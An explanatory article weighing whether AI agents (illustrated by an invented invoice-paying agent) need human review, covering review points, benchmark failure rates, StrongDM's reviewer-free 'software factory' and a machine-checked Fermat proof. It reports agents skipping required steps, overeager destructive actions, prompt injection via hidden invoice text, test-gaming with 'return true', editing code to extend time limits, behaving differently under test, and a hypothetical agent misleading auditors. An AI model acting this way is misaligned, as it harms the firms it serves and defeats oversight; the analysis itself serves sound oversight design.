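# Human review of AI agent workflows: whether agents can run without it

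## What an agent workflow is and what it means to review one

Human review of AI agent workflows means that people check work an organisation has given to AI agents. Companies now give agents whole recurring jobs, such as paying invoices, changing software or answering customers. Some people think humans must keep checking that the agents follow the rules and behave as intended. Others think agents can run with no human reviewer. A third group would have software do the reviewing and call in a person only for exceptions. They disagree partly about how often agents go wrong and how often a reviewer notices, and partly because people use "human review" to mean several quite different jobs.

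Researchers have no settled definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes one from OpenAI, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, which stresses the model's control over its own process. A plainer definition, used in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), works better for questions of review. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes the agent as working in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person.

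That loop is why the need for review is an open question. Conventional payment software follows a script, so a person who has checked the script knows what the software will do with the next invoice. An agent chooses its next step based on what it has just found, so it can handle two similar invoices differently, and checking one does not show what happened to the other.

### An agent that pays invoices

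Take a company that receives 1,000 supplier invoices a day and gives them all to an agent. For a typical invoice the agent takes about twelve actions:

1. Open the email and the attached invoice.
2. Extract the supplier's name, the amounts and the line items.
3. Look up the supplier in the company's register.
4. Search the ledger for an earlier copy of the same invoice.
5. Fetch the purchase order.
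6. Fetch the goods receipt, which is the warehouse's record of what arrived.
7. Compare the three documents line by line.
8. Write to the supplier about any difference.
9. Read the reply.
10. Post the invoice to the ledger.
11. Send the payment.
12. Record the payment and close the case.

The logged sequence of actions for one invoice is an action flow. The whole recurring job is the agent workflow, which involves about 12,000 tool calls a day.

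The company is invented, but the parts of its workflow are real. Accountants call step 7 three-way matching. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents, includes a matching task in which the agent receives six invoices and must post only those that match in full. In one variant, a late correction to a goods receipt, for rejected units, means that an invoice that had matched no longer does. Microsoft sells an agent for the earlier steps. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, it monitors a mailbox, reads up to 500 invoices a day, identifies the supplier and drafts the ledger entry. If it creates a record for a new supplier, that record stays blocked until a person clears it, because finance staff usually confirm a new supplier's bank details by telephone. Microsoft's agent does not post an invoice without a person's approval. The agent in the example also pays invoices.

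The twelve actions carry very different risks. Eight only read or compare. The other four change something, and a company cannot easily take back a payment or an email to a supplier. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from the cloud provider AWS, lets read-only operations run freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for financial transactions.

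### Where a person can stand

A person can review this workflow at five points.

| Point of review | What the person does | What can slip past |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | Agrees to the intended steps before the agent starts a case | A wrong detail in a single action |
| Approving each action | Allows or refuses every tool call before it runs | Whatever a tired reviewer waves through |
| Watching live | Follows the agent at work and interrupts it | A payment that leaves before anyone reacts |
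| Auditing finished flows | Reads the logged actions afterwards, for all cases or a sample | Flows outside the sample; money already gone |
| Checking only the results | Compares payments with invoices | Broken rules that leave the right result |

Approving each action is the strictest form of review and takes by far the most work. At ten seconds a request, 12,000 requests take 33 hours a day, or the full working day of more than four people. If the company requires approval only for payments, a reviewer working at the same pace spends under three hours a day. Approving a plan for each invoice also means 1,000 requests a day, but *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, points out that someone who has approved a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one action. For example, a reviewer could approve the step "Pay the supplier" and the agent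 could later enter the wrong account number.

Standing approvals fall between the two. A reviewer might give a single approval for all payments under €500 to a known supplier, and matching payments then go out without anyone reviewing them. AWS notes that the reviewer's judgement is then exercised when the approval is granted, and it advises setting tight limits on each one.

Much of the literature classifies these arrangements by where a person stands relative to a "loop". A person is in the loop when the process cannot finish without them, as when they must approve plans or actions. A person on the loop stands outside the process but can correct it, as in live monitoring. Sources disagree about how to classify audits. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which follows a taxonomy by the scholars Baum and Laux, counts periodic later review as on the loop, with the correction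 delayed. Pickaxe, a software vendor, classifies later review of outcomes as "out of the loop". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a further category, "over the loop", for a person who sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance.

So "no human in the loop" may mean that nobody ever reviews the agent's work, or that somebody reviews it later. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, describes a case of later review. The software company Dayos lets an agent resolve 60% of its internal IT tickets, such as password resets, with no engineer in the loop to approve its work, but a designated reviewer audits a cross-section of those tickets biweekly.

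Taken strictly, "no human reviewing" removes all five points in the table. People still set the goal, write the rules, decide what the agent may access, see monthly totals and answer the phone when a supplier complains. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, classes limits that people set in advance as a form of oversight. Such limits can prevent a good deal of harm, since an agent without access to the payment system cannot pay anyone, but they do not show what the agent did with the access it has.

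### Result, compliance and intent

A review may check whether the result is right, whether the agent followed the rules along the way, or whether it did what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) intended. An agent can pass one of these checks and fail another.

Suppose a supplier bills the company €8,400 for forty office chairs. The company requires a check of the goods receipt before any payment, but the agent skips that check (step 6) and pays. All the chairs did arrive, the price was as agreed, and the money went to the right account, so the ledger looks exactly as it would if the agent had followed the rule. If only thirty chairs had arrived, the same shortcut would have cost the company €2,100.

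An agent can get the result right and follow the rules but still miss the intent of the request. For example, a finance director tells an agent to clear the invoice backlog before the end of the month. The agent pays every valid invoice at once, including those not due for sixty days. Each payment is correct and no rule forbids early payment, but the director wanted the agent to sort the queue and keep the cash.

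The three checks need different material. Checking the result requires the ledger and the bank statement. Checking compliance requires the action flow, and Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a timeline of every step for this purpose. Checking intent requires knowing what the principal wanted, which may not be written down anywhere.

Tests show that agents often reach the right result without following the required process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven AI models through 120 simulated customer-service tasks in regulated fields. In one example, two agents file identical disputes with a bank, but only one gives the customer a notice that US rules require in that case. Across 840 runs, 55.5% reached the right outcome but failed a process check, and only 13.8% passed on both counts. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents that help patients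 obtain care. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a necessary permission. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) scored policy compliance and respect for the user's intent separately from success, and found violations in 27–78% of reported successes, depending on the model and the task.

The evidence closest to the invoice agent gives a much lower figure. *Beyond Task Success* (Huang, Chua and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models in a system that takes card payments and must ask the user to confirm before it charges the card. Ten models sometimes skipped that step when the request was blunt, such as "Process my payment", and every hidden deviation followed the same shortcut. For GPT-4.1, which completed every payment task, the published score implies four or five skipped confirmations in 1,250 payment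 runs.

The range from under 1% to 78% reflects how the studies graded the agents as much as how the agents behaved. Huang and colleagues looked at one fixed sequence of steps, whereas Yu and colleagues failed a run for any single lapse and used an AI model to judge the wording of conversations. None of these rates applies to a real accounts department, but a reviewer there who looks only at results will still miss the broken rules, however many there are.

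### Four ways a flow goes wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's coding agent decides which actions may run without a person's approval. It gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Its examples come from software work, but each has a counterpart in invoice processing.

An overeager agent understands its user's goal but does more to achieve it than the user would allow. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of a program's code), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. The invoice agent would be overeager if, after the bank rejected a payment, it found another account number in an old email and paid that account instead. Such actions are hard to spot because they look like sensible problem-solving.

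An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, such as when it treats a shared system as a test copy. In a related case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. An invoice agent would make a similar mistake if it confused two suppliers with nearly the same name and paid the wrong one.

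In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's. Anthropic gives the example of an email with instructions to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. For the invoice agent, an attacker could add a line of white text to a PDF with a notice that the supplier's bank account has changed. This workflow is exposed because it has to read invoices from strangers. Microsoft recommends not giving vendors the address of the monitored mailbox, so that employees see each invoice first and can spot fraud.

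The last cause is a model that pursues a goal of its own. When its Claude 4.6 models were current, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each new model for it. The invoice case is therefore hypothetical. In it, an agent was rewarded in training for closing invoices quickly, so it marks disputed ones as settled and words its notes to keep an auditor from looking further.

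All four can end in the same payment to the same wrong account, and in each case the payment should be stopped. They differ in what a reviewer can learn from the record. A reviewer can usually find an honest mistake by comparing the payment with the supplier's file. After a prompt injection, the workflow may look normal because the cause is in a document the reviewer never opens. A model with its own goal may shape what goes into the record. IMDA warns more generally that the reasoning an agent writes out may not accurately explain its actions.

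### Measuring a reviewer

Three rates describe how well a reviewer, human or software, performs. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share of those actions that the reviewer lets through. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops.

Suppose 20 of the day's 12,000 actions are wrong, and a reviewer has a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The reviewer stops 18 wrong actions and lets 2 through, but also stops about 120 harmless ones, so roughly seven in eight stops are needless. When wrong actions are rare, even a small false-alarm rate causes most of the interruptions.

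The share of requests a reviewer approves is a poor substitute for these rates. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often people reject or change an agent's actions, since a low figure may signal rubber-stamping. But in this example, a flawless reviewer would approve 99.8% of actions, and one who never looked would approve 100%.

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing which actions were wrong. Testers can prepare cases with known answers. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes 60 such invoices, scores the share of faulty ones that an AI screening tool flags, and treats a miss as the more serious error. Real cases are scarcer. Anthropic could collect only 52 overeager actions from actual use of its coding agent, because for each one the agent had to attempt something dangerous and a person had to record it.

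The size of the sample limits how many faults an audit can find. A perfect auditor who reads 50 of the 1,000 daily flows will find, on average, 5% of the faulty ones, and only after the money has left. The same sample is more likely to reveal a fault that repeats. If the agent mishandles one invoice in twenty, the auditor has a 92% chance of seeing an example on the first day. A fault as rare as GPT-4.1's skipped confirmation would appear in the sample on about one day in six.

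## The case for continued human review

People who want human review to continue expect agents to keep making mistakes. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that human oversight "will always be necessary" because failure is "a normal and ordinary part of agentic systems". An agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions. They write that better agents will fail less often but will still fail, and that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee because people grow complacent.

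Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review everything they do, and their argument does not require a person to approve every action. It therefore matters which kind of review the argument supports.

### The papers against full autonomy

Two papers from 2025 define "fully autonomous" more narrowly than their titles suggest. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems on five levels by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, a multi-step agent decides which of its available functions to use, when to use them and whether to carry on. Only the fifth level, where the system writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints", counts as full autonomy.

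The invoice agent is at the fourth level, since it picks its own steps but the company decides which tools it has. The paper's main conclusion therefore does not cover it, even if nobody reviews its work. A coding agent comes much closer to being covered, because it routinely writes and runs code.

The paper's broader claim, that risk rises as people cede control, does apply to the invoice agent. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They sorted these into 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and reasoned about how greater autonomy would affect each one. They concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security rise with each level of autonomy. Efficiency and usefulness could rise too, but they found "no clear benefit" in making agents fully autonomous, and they prefer systems that keep some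 human control. The paper is an ethical analysis and reports no failure rates, so a company cannot use it to decide when a reviewer is worth the cost. A company could also keep some human control by limiting the agent's tools, without having anyone review what the agent does.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define fully autonomous AI as AI that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They refuse to set a date after which people could stop overseeing AI, because some of their twelve arguments apply indefinitely. For example, they argue that models learn prejudice and deception from human data, and that people have not outgrown either. An agent that pays invoices because its company told it to does not meet their definition of full autonomy, so the case for reviewing ordinary workflows needs a different argument.

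### The argument in five premises

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, provide much of that argument. They are severe critics of review as companies now practise it, and hold that "oversight degrades the overseer", but they want better review and not less of it. Some of the evidence comes from Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, who wrote with guidance from over 100 experts. They make no policy recommendations, so they count as a source for the premises and not as supporters of the conclusion. At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

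1. An agent chooses its own steps, so tests before launch cannot cover every action flow.
2. A correct result does not show how the agent reached it.
3. Models, tools, data and rules change after approval, so past compliance does not establish present compliance.
4. Some harms cannot be undone.
5. Someone who can answer for the work must know what the agent did.

The conclusion is that people must keep reviewing what agents do after launch. The main papers behind it are not independent, because they share authors. Mitchell and Ghosh wrote both the 2025 and the 2026 paper, and Passi co-wrote the 2026 paper and *The Oversight Fallacy*.

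### What tests and results leave out

The invoice agent illustrates the first premise. If it had only three options at each of its twelve steps, it could handle a single invoice in more than 530,000 ways. Mitchell and colleagues add that testing multi-step behaviour costs much more than testing single answers, so most companies that deploy agents cannot afford to test them widely.

Tests don't have to cover every case, for an AI agent or a new accounts clerk, if the tested cases closely resemble the real work. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do for AI. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before launch does not reliably predict what happens in use. In one example, researchers got around a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, and in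 experiments some have behaved differently in the two settings. Running more tests of the same kind would not fix this problem.

Gaps in testing are therefore a reason to examine the agent's real action flows, which an audit does. Mitchell and colleagues go further and conclude that someone must assess the agent while it runs, but gaps in testing alone do not establish this. An audit on Friday can find a flow from Tuesday that no test had covered, and live monitoring is better only if the damage from that flow needed to be dealt with before Friday.

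Passi and Singh give an unusually clear example supporting the second premise. The laboratory they observed was testing agents on ordinary research tasks, including comparing how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers noticed the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps. The same shortcut could have given a wrong answer with another set of flies.

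Passi and Singh also describe a test of the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system should have made them run faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

These are single cases and don't show how often this happens, but they support auditing the steps as well as the results. The fly case also suggests that human auditors can catch problems that no automatic check covers yet. The laboratory can now write a check for the shortcut, but a scientist first had to notice that the agent had skipped a step that mattered. The argument for auditing steps is weak when only the result matters, as when an agent looks up a telephone number.

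The third premise holds as a matter of logic. If the invoice company decides in June that every new supplier needs a second check, six months of clean flows up to May cannot show that the agent follows the new rule. Changes to the model can be harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had retrained to sound warmer. The retrained models were 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company whose model provider made such a change could rerun its old tests and find nothing wrong.

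This premise supports checking the agent after every known change, and periodically in case of unknown ones. It does not require constant monitoring. How often agents drift in practice cannot be inferred from the premise and has to be measured.

### Harm that cannot be undone, and people who must answer for it

Of the five premises, only irreversible harm directly supports requiring approval before an action, since an audit or live monitoring may come too late. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency kill switches and rollbacks, two traditional ways to limit damage, might not work for agents. Agents may also work for hours or days without anyone watching. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, is quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* as saying that "having AIs that are more autonomous means less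 oversight."

Even so, the premise covers only some actions, such as the invoice agent's payments and emails to suppliers. Approval also has to prevent more in losses than it costs. If a reviewer costs €40 an hour and spends ten seconds on each of 1,000 payments a day, approval costs about €110 a day. The company could also make the harm reversible by holding all payments until the evening, so that a reviewer could audit the day's flows before any money left.

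In 1980, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing separate warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) cite the incident as a reason to keep human control. It also shows that reviewers need a second source of information. Someone who approves a payment after reading only the agent's summary of the invoice has nothing to check that summary against.

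The last premise concerns responsibility. Passi and Singh warn that users can become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures that others shaped. This happens when an organisation holds someone accountable for an agent's work without giving them a real view of how the agent made its decisions. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility for AI systems is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that it can be hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

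A person can answer for work without approving each part of it in advance. A manager answers for her staff without seeing everything they do, as long as she can find out afterwards. The premise therefore supports good records and audits by someone with the time and expertise to understand them. Approving each action could make matters worse, since people would be putting their names to actions they may not have understood. Records alone are not enough, because they can be too long to review easily. Passi and Singh describe Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which had to find the two cities where US presidents were born that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long, about the length of a research paper.

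Of the five premises, only this one is a reason for the reviewer to be human. The other four (gaps in testing, misleading results, later changes and irreversible harm) are reasons to check an agent's work, but software might do the checking.

### When the user decides what is correct

One reason to keep human review is that what counts as correct may depend on the user's judgement, and may change while the agent is working. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, when they watched people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first of three studies, each with twelve participants, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if it visited four times in a year. Daily ticket prices varied by day. The three participants who noticed this wanted calculations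 that would have given different answers: one based on the average price, one on the highest and one on weekends only.

In another task, the agent had to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. One participant was given five of the six and called that "probably good enough". Others changed the request once they saw what the agent had found, for example by adding dishes to an order or asking for another format. The paper concludes that user review is "likely to remain a critical practice even as models improve".

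If part of the standard does not exist until the user sees the work, no test fixed in advance can fully replace the user. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly rejects the assumption that there is a "ground-truth" notion of which actions are risky. If it is right, two careful reviewers could disagree about the same action without either being wrong.

The argument is stronger for some kinds of work than for others. The participants in the first study were employees of a large technology firm, and their assigned tasks were one-off errands. Paying invoices is a recurring job with written rules, and whether an invoice matches its purchase order is not a matter of taste. Judgement matters more in unusual cases, such as when a supplier disputes a charge, or when a finance director says "clear the backlog" but does not mean "pay everything today". Bolling (2026), who runs an investor-relations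 technology company, makes a business version of this argument in *When the machine should stop and call a human*. She thinks firms must decide when a person should be "involved, not just notified", especially in decisions about relationships, such as which customer needs a telephone call.

An agent can also settle some of these matters by asking. Participants wanted more clarifying questions, and two wanted them grouped into a single interruption. When the agent stopped for approval, several wanted to suggest an alternative, but the system only let them accept or reject. These findings support letting the person who set the task discuss the plan and results with the agent, but give little support to having someone else approve each action. Participants also missed important errors, so even when their judgement is needed, they may not use it well.

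### Would better alignment make review unnecessary?

The strongest objection to continued review is that better alignment will make it pointless. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If agents reliably did this, a reviewer would find almost nothing to stop. Mitchell and colleagues answer two versions of this objection.

The stronger version is that technical progress removes the need for oversight altogether. They reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that regulations and safety frameworks require oversight now. Both points are true now, but neither shows that review will always be needed, and a legal requirement does not prove that review does any good. Their better reply is that a perfect agent is unrealistic, partly because agents serve people whose needs conflict. In the invoice company, the finance director may want to hold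 on to cash while the purchasing manager wants to pay suppliers early. Even a perfectly aligned agent cannot satisfy both, so somebody has to decide between them.

The other version relies on preference-based training, in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. In theory, people could give low ratings to anything that made oversight harder. Mitchell and colleagues respond that users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs, even when these make them less sceptical. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it reads well. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which give the next reviewer even less reason to look closely. They conclude that such training can help only if someone checks the approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. They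 cite evidence that users prefer agreeable models, but they present the full feedback loop as a possibility, without showing it in a deployed agent.

Even an agent that wants exactly what its company wants can also make mistakes, such as confusing two suppliers with similar names. The objection is therefore more convincing as a claim about reliability in general, which affects how much review is worthwhile. Suppose the invoice agent improved from 20 wrong actions a day to one in a five-day week. A reviewer who had to approve each action and never missed an error would need about 167 hours to catch that one. Auditing 50 of the week's 5,000 flows at the same pace would take less than two hours, but would have only a 1% chance of including the faulty one.

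## The case for running agents with no human review

If a reviewer needs 167 hours to catch one wrong action, a company might protect itself better by spending those hours elsewhere. People who would drop human review would spend them stating exactly what the agent must achieve and writing tests that reject anything else. They argue that if the tests are good enough, having a person read the agent's work adds delay and yields few corrections.

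StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can access a firm's computer systems, has turned this view into two rules: people may not write the code, and they may not review it. McCarthy (2026) sets out these rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* and calls the result a software factory. Others call it a dark factory, after plants where robots work with the lights off.

### How the software factory works

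McCarthy, StrongDM's co-founder and technology chief, started the three-person team in July 2025. Late in 2024, he had noticed that with a new version of Claude 3.5, an agent's code grew more correct over a long job. Until then, mistakes had piled up until the program broke. The team decided to write nothing by hand, but soon found that when the tests were narrow, an agent would pass them by writing "return true", a line that reports success whatever happens, in a program that did nothing useful. Much of the factory's design is a response to that shortcut.

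Work begins with a specification, or "seed". According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, it can be a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), a follow-up by a member of the team, calls for a much more detailed specification that sets out what must become true, what the agent must leave alone, what evidence it must return and when it should stop without changing anything. Without permission to stop, an agent told to fix a bug that doesn't exist may invent one and patch it.

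The team then needs tests that the agents cannot rewrite. An ordinary test sits in the same code the agent is changing, so the agent can alter the test to fit the program. StrongDM uses "scenarios", which describe a user's task from start to finish, such as a new employee asking for access to a company system. The team often keeps these outside the code, where the coding agents cannot see them. McCarthy compares them to the data researchers hold back when training a model.

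Much of StrongDM's software contains AI models, so the same scenario can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The team therefore runs the scenarios repeatedly and has an AI model judge the results. The score, called "satisfaction", is the fraction of all runs that would probably satisfy the user. If 200 scenarios run 50 times each and the judge accepts 9,700 of the 10,000 runs, satisfaction is 97%. This average can hide a serious fault, because two scenarios that fail every time lower it by only one percentage point.

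The scenarios run against simulated copies of six outside services, including the login service Okta and the messaging service Slack. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on these copies without hitting the real services' usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous on a live system. The agents revise the software until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

This volume of testing is an advantage over human review. If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. To show that the invoice agent mishandles fewer than one invoice in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. That would take 30 days with real invoices, but ten hours with simulated ones at 3,000 an hour. The calculation assumes that the simulated invoices resemble real ones and that the judge detects failures correctly.

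### What people still do

StrongDM reserves human effort for "intent specification and systems-level correction". People decide what the software should do, shape the scenarios and set the constraints. When a run fails, they look for the cause and fix the process instead of the code. For example, if an agent makes a reckless edit, they restrict its tools.

The team no longer reads the code, but the factory does not strictly remove human review, because anyone who investigates a failed run is auditing it. Mechanical Orchard's *The Software Dark Factory* describes a similar arrangement at a company that replaces old computer systems. People define the work at the start and accept the result at the end, with only automated checks in between. If a person has to make a judgement partway through, Mechanical Orchard takes that as a sign that the problem may not suit a dark factory.

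The follow-up from StrongDM's team is more cautious than the two rules. Its author prefers a version in which obvious work goes through by itself and "the scary stuff hits a checkpoint and waits for a human". Finished work arrives as a proposed change, along with the run that failed before the change, the run that passed after it and a note on anything still uncertain. A developer can then judge what the change does without reading every line.

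### Work that a machine can check completely

The best case for dropping review comes from mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a proof of it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The proof is 13 million lines long, so a person reading 500 lines an hour would need 26,000 hours, or about 13 working years, to finish it.

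Agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem without needing human review. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, gave occasional instructions, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", which Anthropic quotes in its announcement. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after moving to a platform with a shared map of what they had proved and what remained.

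The agents usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. On the last day, however, an agent reported that it had approved a false intermediate statement. Another agent refuted the statement by calculating a case that the first had checked only by argument. Such a mistake could waste time, but it could not put a false step into the finished proof unless Lean had a bug.

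Anthropic's team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems, built them as a single project and ran two outside checking tools. One tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended theorem and not a similar-looking one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, also compiled the code. He looked for cheating because researchers had recently found bugs in Lean that an agent could in principle exploit. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he had an agent flag everything that was neither a definition nor a proof, and inspected the roughly 100 lines it returned.

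Anthropic later repeated the exercise with no researcher steering. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, gave 1,000 agents a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, each working in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no internet access. The result needed almost no human checking because Lean could confirm that the proof was right. But Lean could not show whether an agent had tried to get out of its sandbox, so Anthropic also used software to review the agents' behavior. An automated classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

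Most work has no equivalent of Lean. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents, working without active human intervention, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system. Building Linux is a demanding test, but a compiler could pass it and still mistranslate some other program.

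### Four conditions, applied to invoices

The argument for dropping review holds only if the specification is complete, the agent cannot game the test, side effects are contained and errors are reversible. The Fermat project met all four conditions about as well as any real work can. The invoice agent meets them for only part of its job.

The invoice company can write down most of what it wants. The agent should pay only when the invoice, purchase order and goods receipt agree, only to the account in the supplier register, and not before the due date. The company might not think to include the last rule until the agent clears a backlog by paying sixty days early. Coding has the same problem. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports that the agent's code passed functional tests on 64.8% of tasks but security tests on only 36.9%. On at least 27.9%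 of tasks, the code worked but failed the security tests, and a company that had specified only the function would have accepted it. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has an interest in such findings. For a disputed charge, the invoice company may have no rule to write down.

To build a test the agent cannot game, the company could hold back old invoices with known answers and run the agent on them, using copies of its ledger and bank. Mechanical Orchard similarly runs an old system and its replacement on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The answers come from clerks' past decisions, so no AI wrote them, but they include any mistakes the clerks made. Since the agent decides each case afresh, its score on these invoices is only an estimate of how often it will be right, and it may behave differently later. Once the agent is working, a separate program can compare each payment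 with the supplier register and the goods receipt. The agent must not be able to edit either record, because it could then change an account number in the register and a payment to the wrong account would still match.

Side effects are harder to contain in accounting than in mathematics. The Fermat agents could finish their job inside a sandbox, but the invoice agent has to send real money out of the company. The company can still limit the damage by having the bank refuse payments to unregistered accounts, capping each payment and the daily total, and restricting emails to suppliers to a few fixed templates.

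A developer can often undo an error in code by restoring an earlier version, but payments are often irreversible. Without a human reviewer, holding payments until the evening helps only if a program checks them in the meantime, for example by searching for duplicates. If no program does, the company must be able to afford the losses. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 goes wrong, which is one every ten days, and the average loss is €500. Unreviewed errors then cost €50 a day, which is €60 less than paying a person to approve every payment. A single forged invoice for €200,000 would wipe out more than nine years of those savings, even if the company processed invoices every day of the year.

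Based on these figures, the company could reasonably stop human review of small, fully matched payments to established suppliers. It would still need people to review large payments, disputes and payments to new suppliers, because it either lacks a complete rule for them or cannot afford the loss from an error.

### When agents also write the test

In StrongDM's factory, agents write the code, agents built the copies of outside services, and a model judges the results. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* calls this circular. Human testers are useful partly because their assumptions differ from the programmer's, and that difference shrinks when a model judges code written by a model. The article also raises the question of who would be liable if unreviewed security software failed.

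StrongDM responds by hiding the scenarios, keeping the judge out of the coding agents' reach and testing the software's behavior from the outside. This works fairly well against an agent that tailors its code to the test, but does much less about errors that both the agent and the judge miss. Suppose the invoice agent mishandles 20 invoices a day and an automated judge misses 10% of errors. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the agent's mistakes, two bad invoices get through. If both misread the same invoice layout, all 20 could get through, and running more tests would only repeat the wrong verdict.

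The copies of outside services have a partial safeguard against this. Their creator, Jay Taylor, aimed to make each one fully compatible with the popular public software libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service. Such a library gives the team a standard that its own agents did not write. But a library covers only the functions of the service that it uses, and StrongDM's team acknowledges in its follow-up that a copy can drift from the real service. The team also lists ways a factory can fail, including a verifier that checks the wrong thing and an agent that learns to satisfy the tests instead of the user.

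*How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) is a sympathetic outside assessment by a software developer who writes about AI. Willison visited the team in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations. He compares the hidden scenarios to an external quality-assurance team, which is expensive but very effective. He also writes that security software is the last thing he would expect anyone to build from unreviewed AI code, and he considers it an open question how to prove that such code works.

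Willison also has doubts about the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room for improvement. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price. The invoice company would pay a person far less to approve its payments, so testing on this scale makes sense only if the company can spread the cost over much more work.

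### Results since February

McCarthy's account from February 2026 gives no defect rate, no security audit and no comparison with human-reviewed code. The team did publish some software that outsiders can inspect, including about 32,000 lines of a system for storing agents' histories. The follow-up in May added practical advice but no results. Its author wrote that the most exciting uses were hard to explain "without showing receipts" and hoped to write about them six months later.

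Most of the people making this case also have something to sell. BriefGlance's *Delinea Acquires StrongDM to Fortify AI Agent Security with Continuous Authorization* reports that Delinea, which sells access controls for AI agents among other things, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March. Mechanical Orchard sells the modernisation work it describes, and its article gives no figures on how often the new systems fail. Anthropic sells the models that wrote the Fermat proof, but it published the proof in full, so anyone with a large enough computer can check it without trusting the company.

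## The case for automated review with people called in for exceptions

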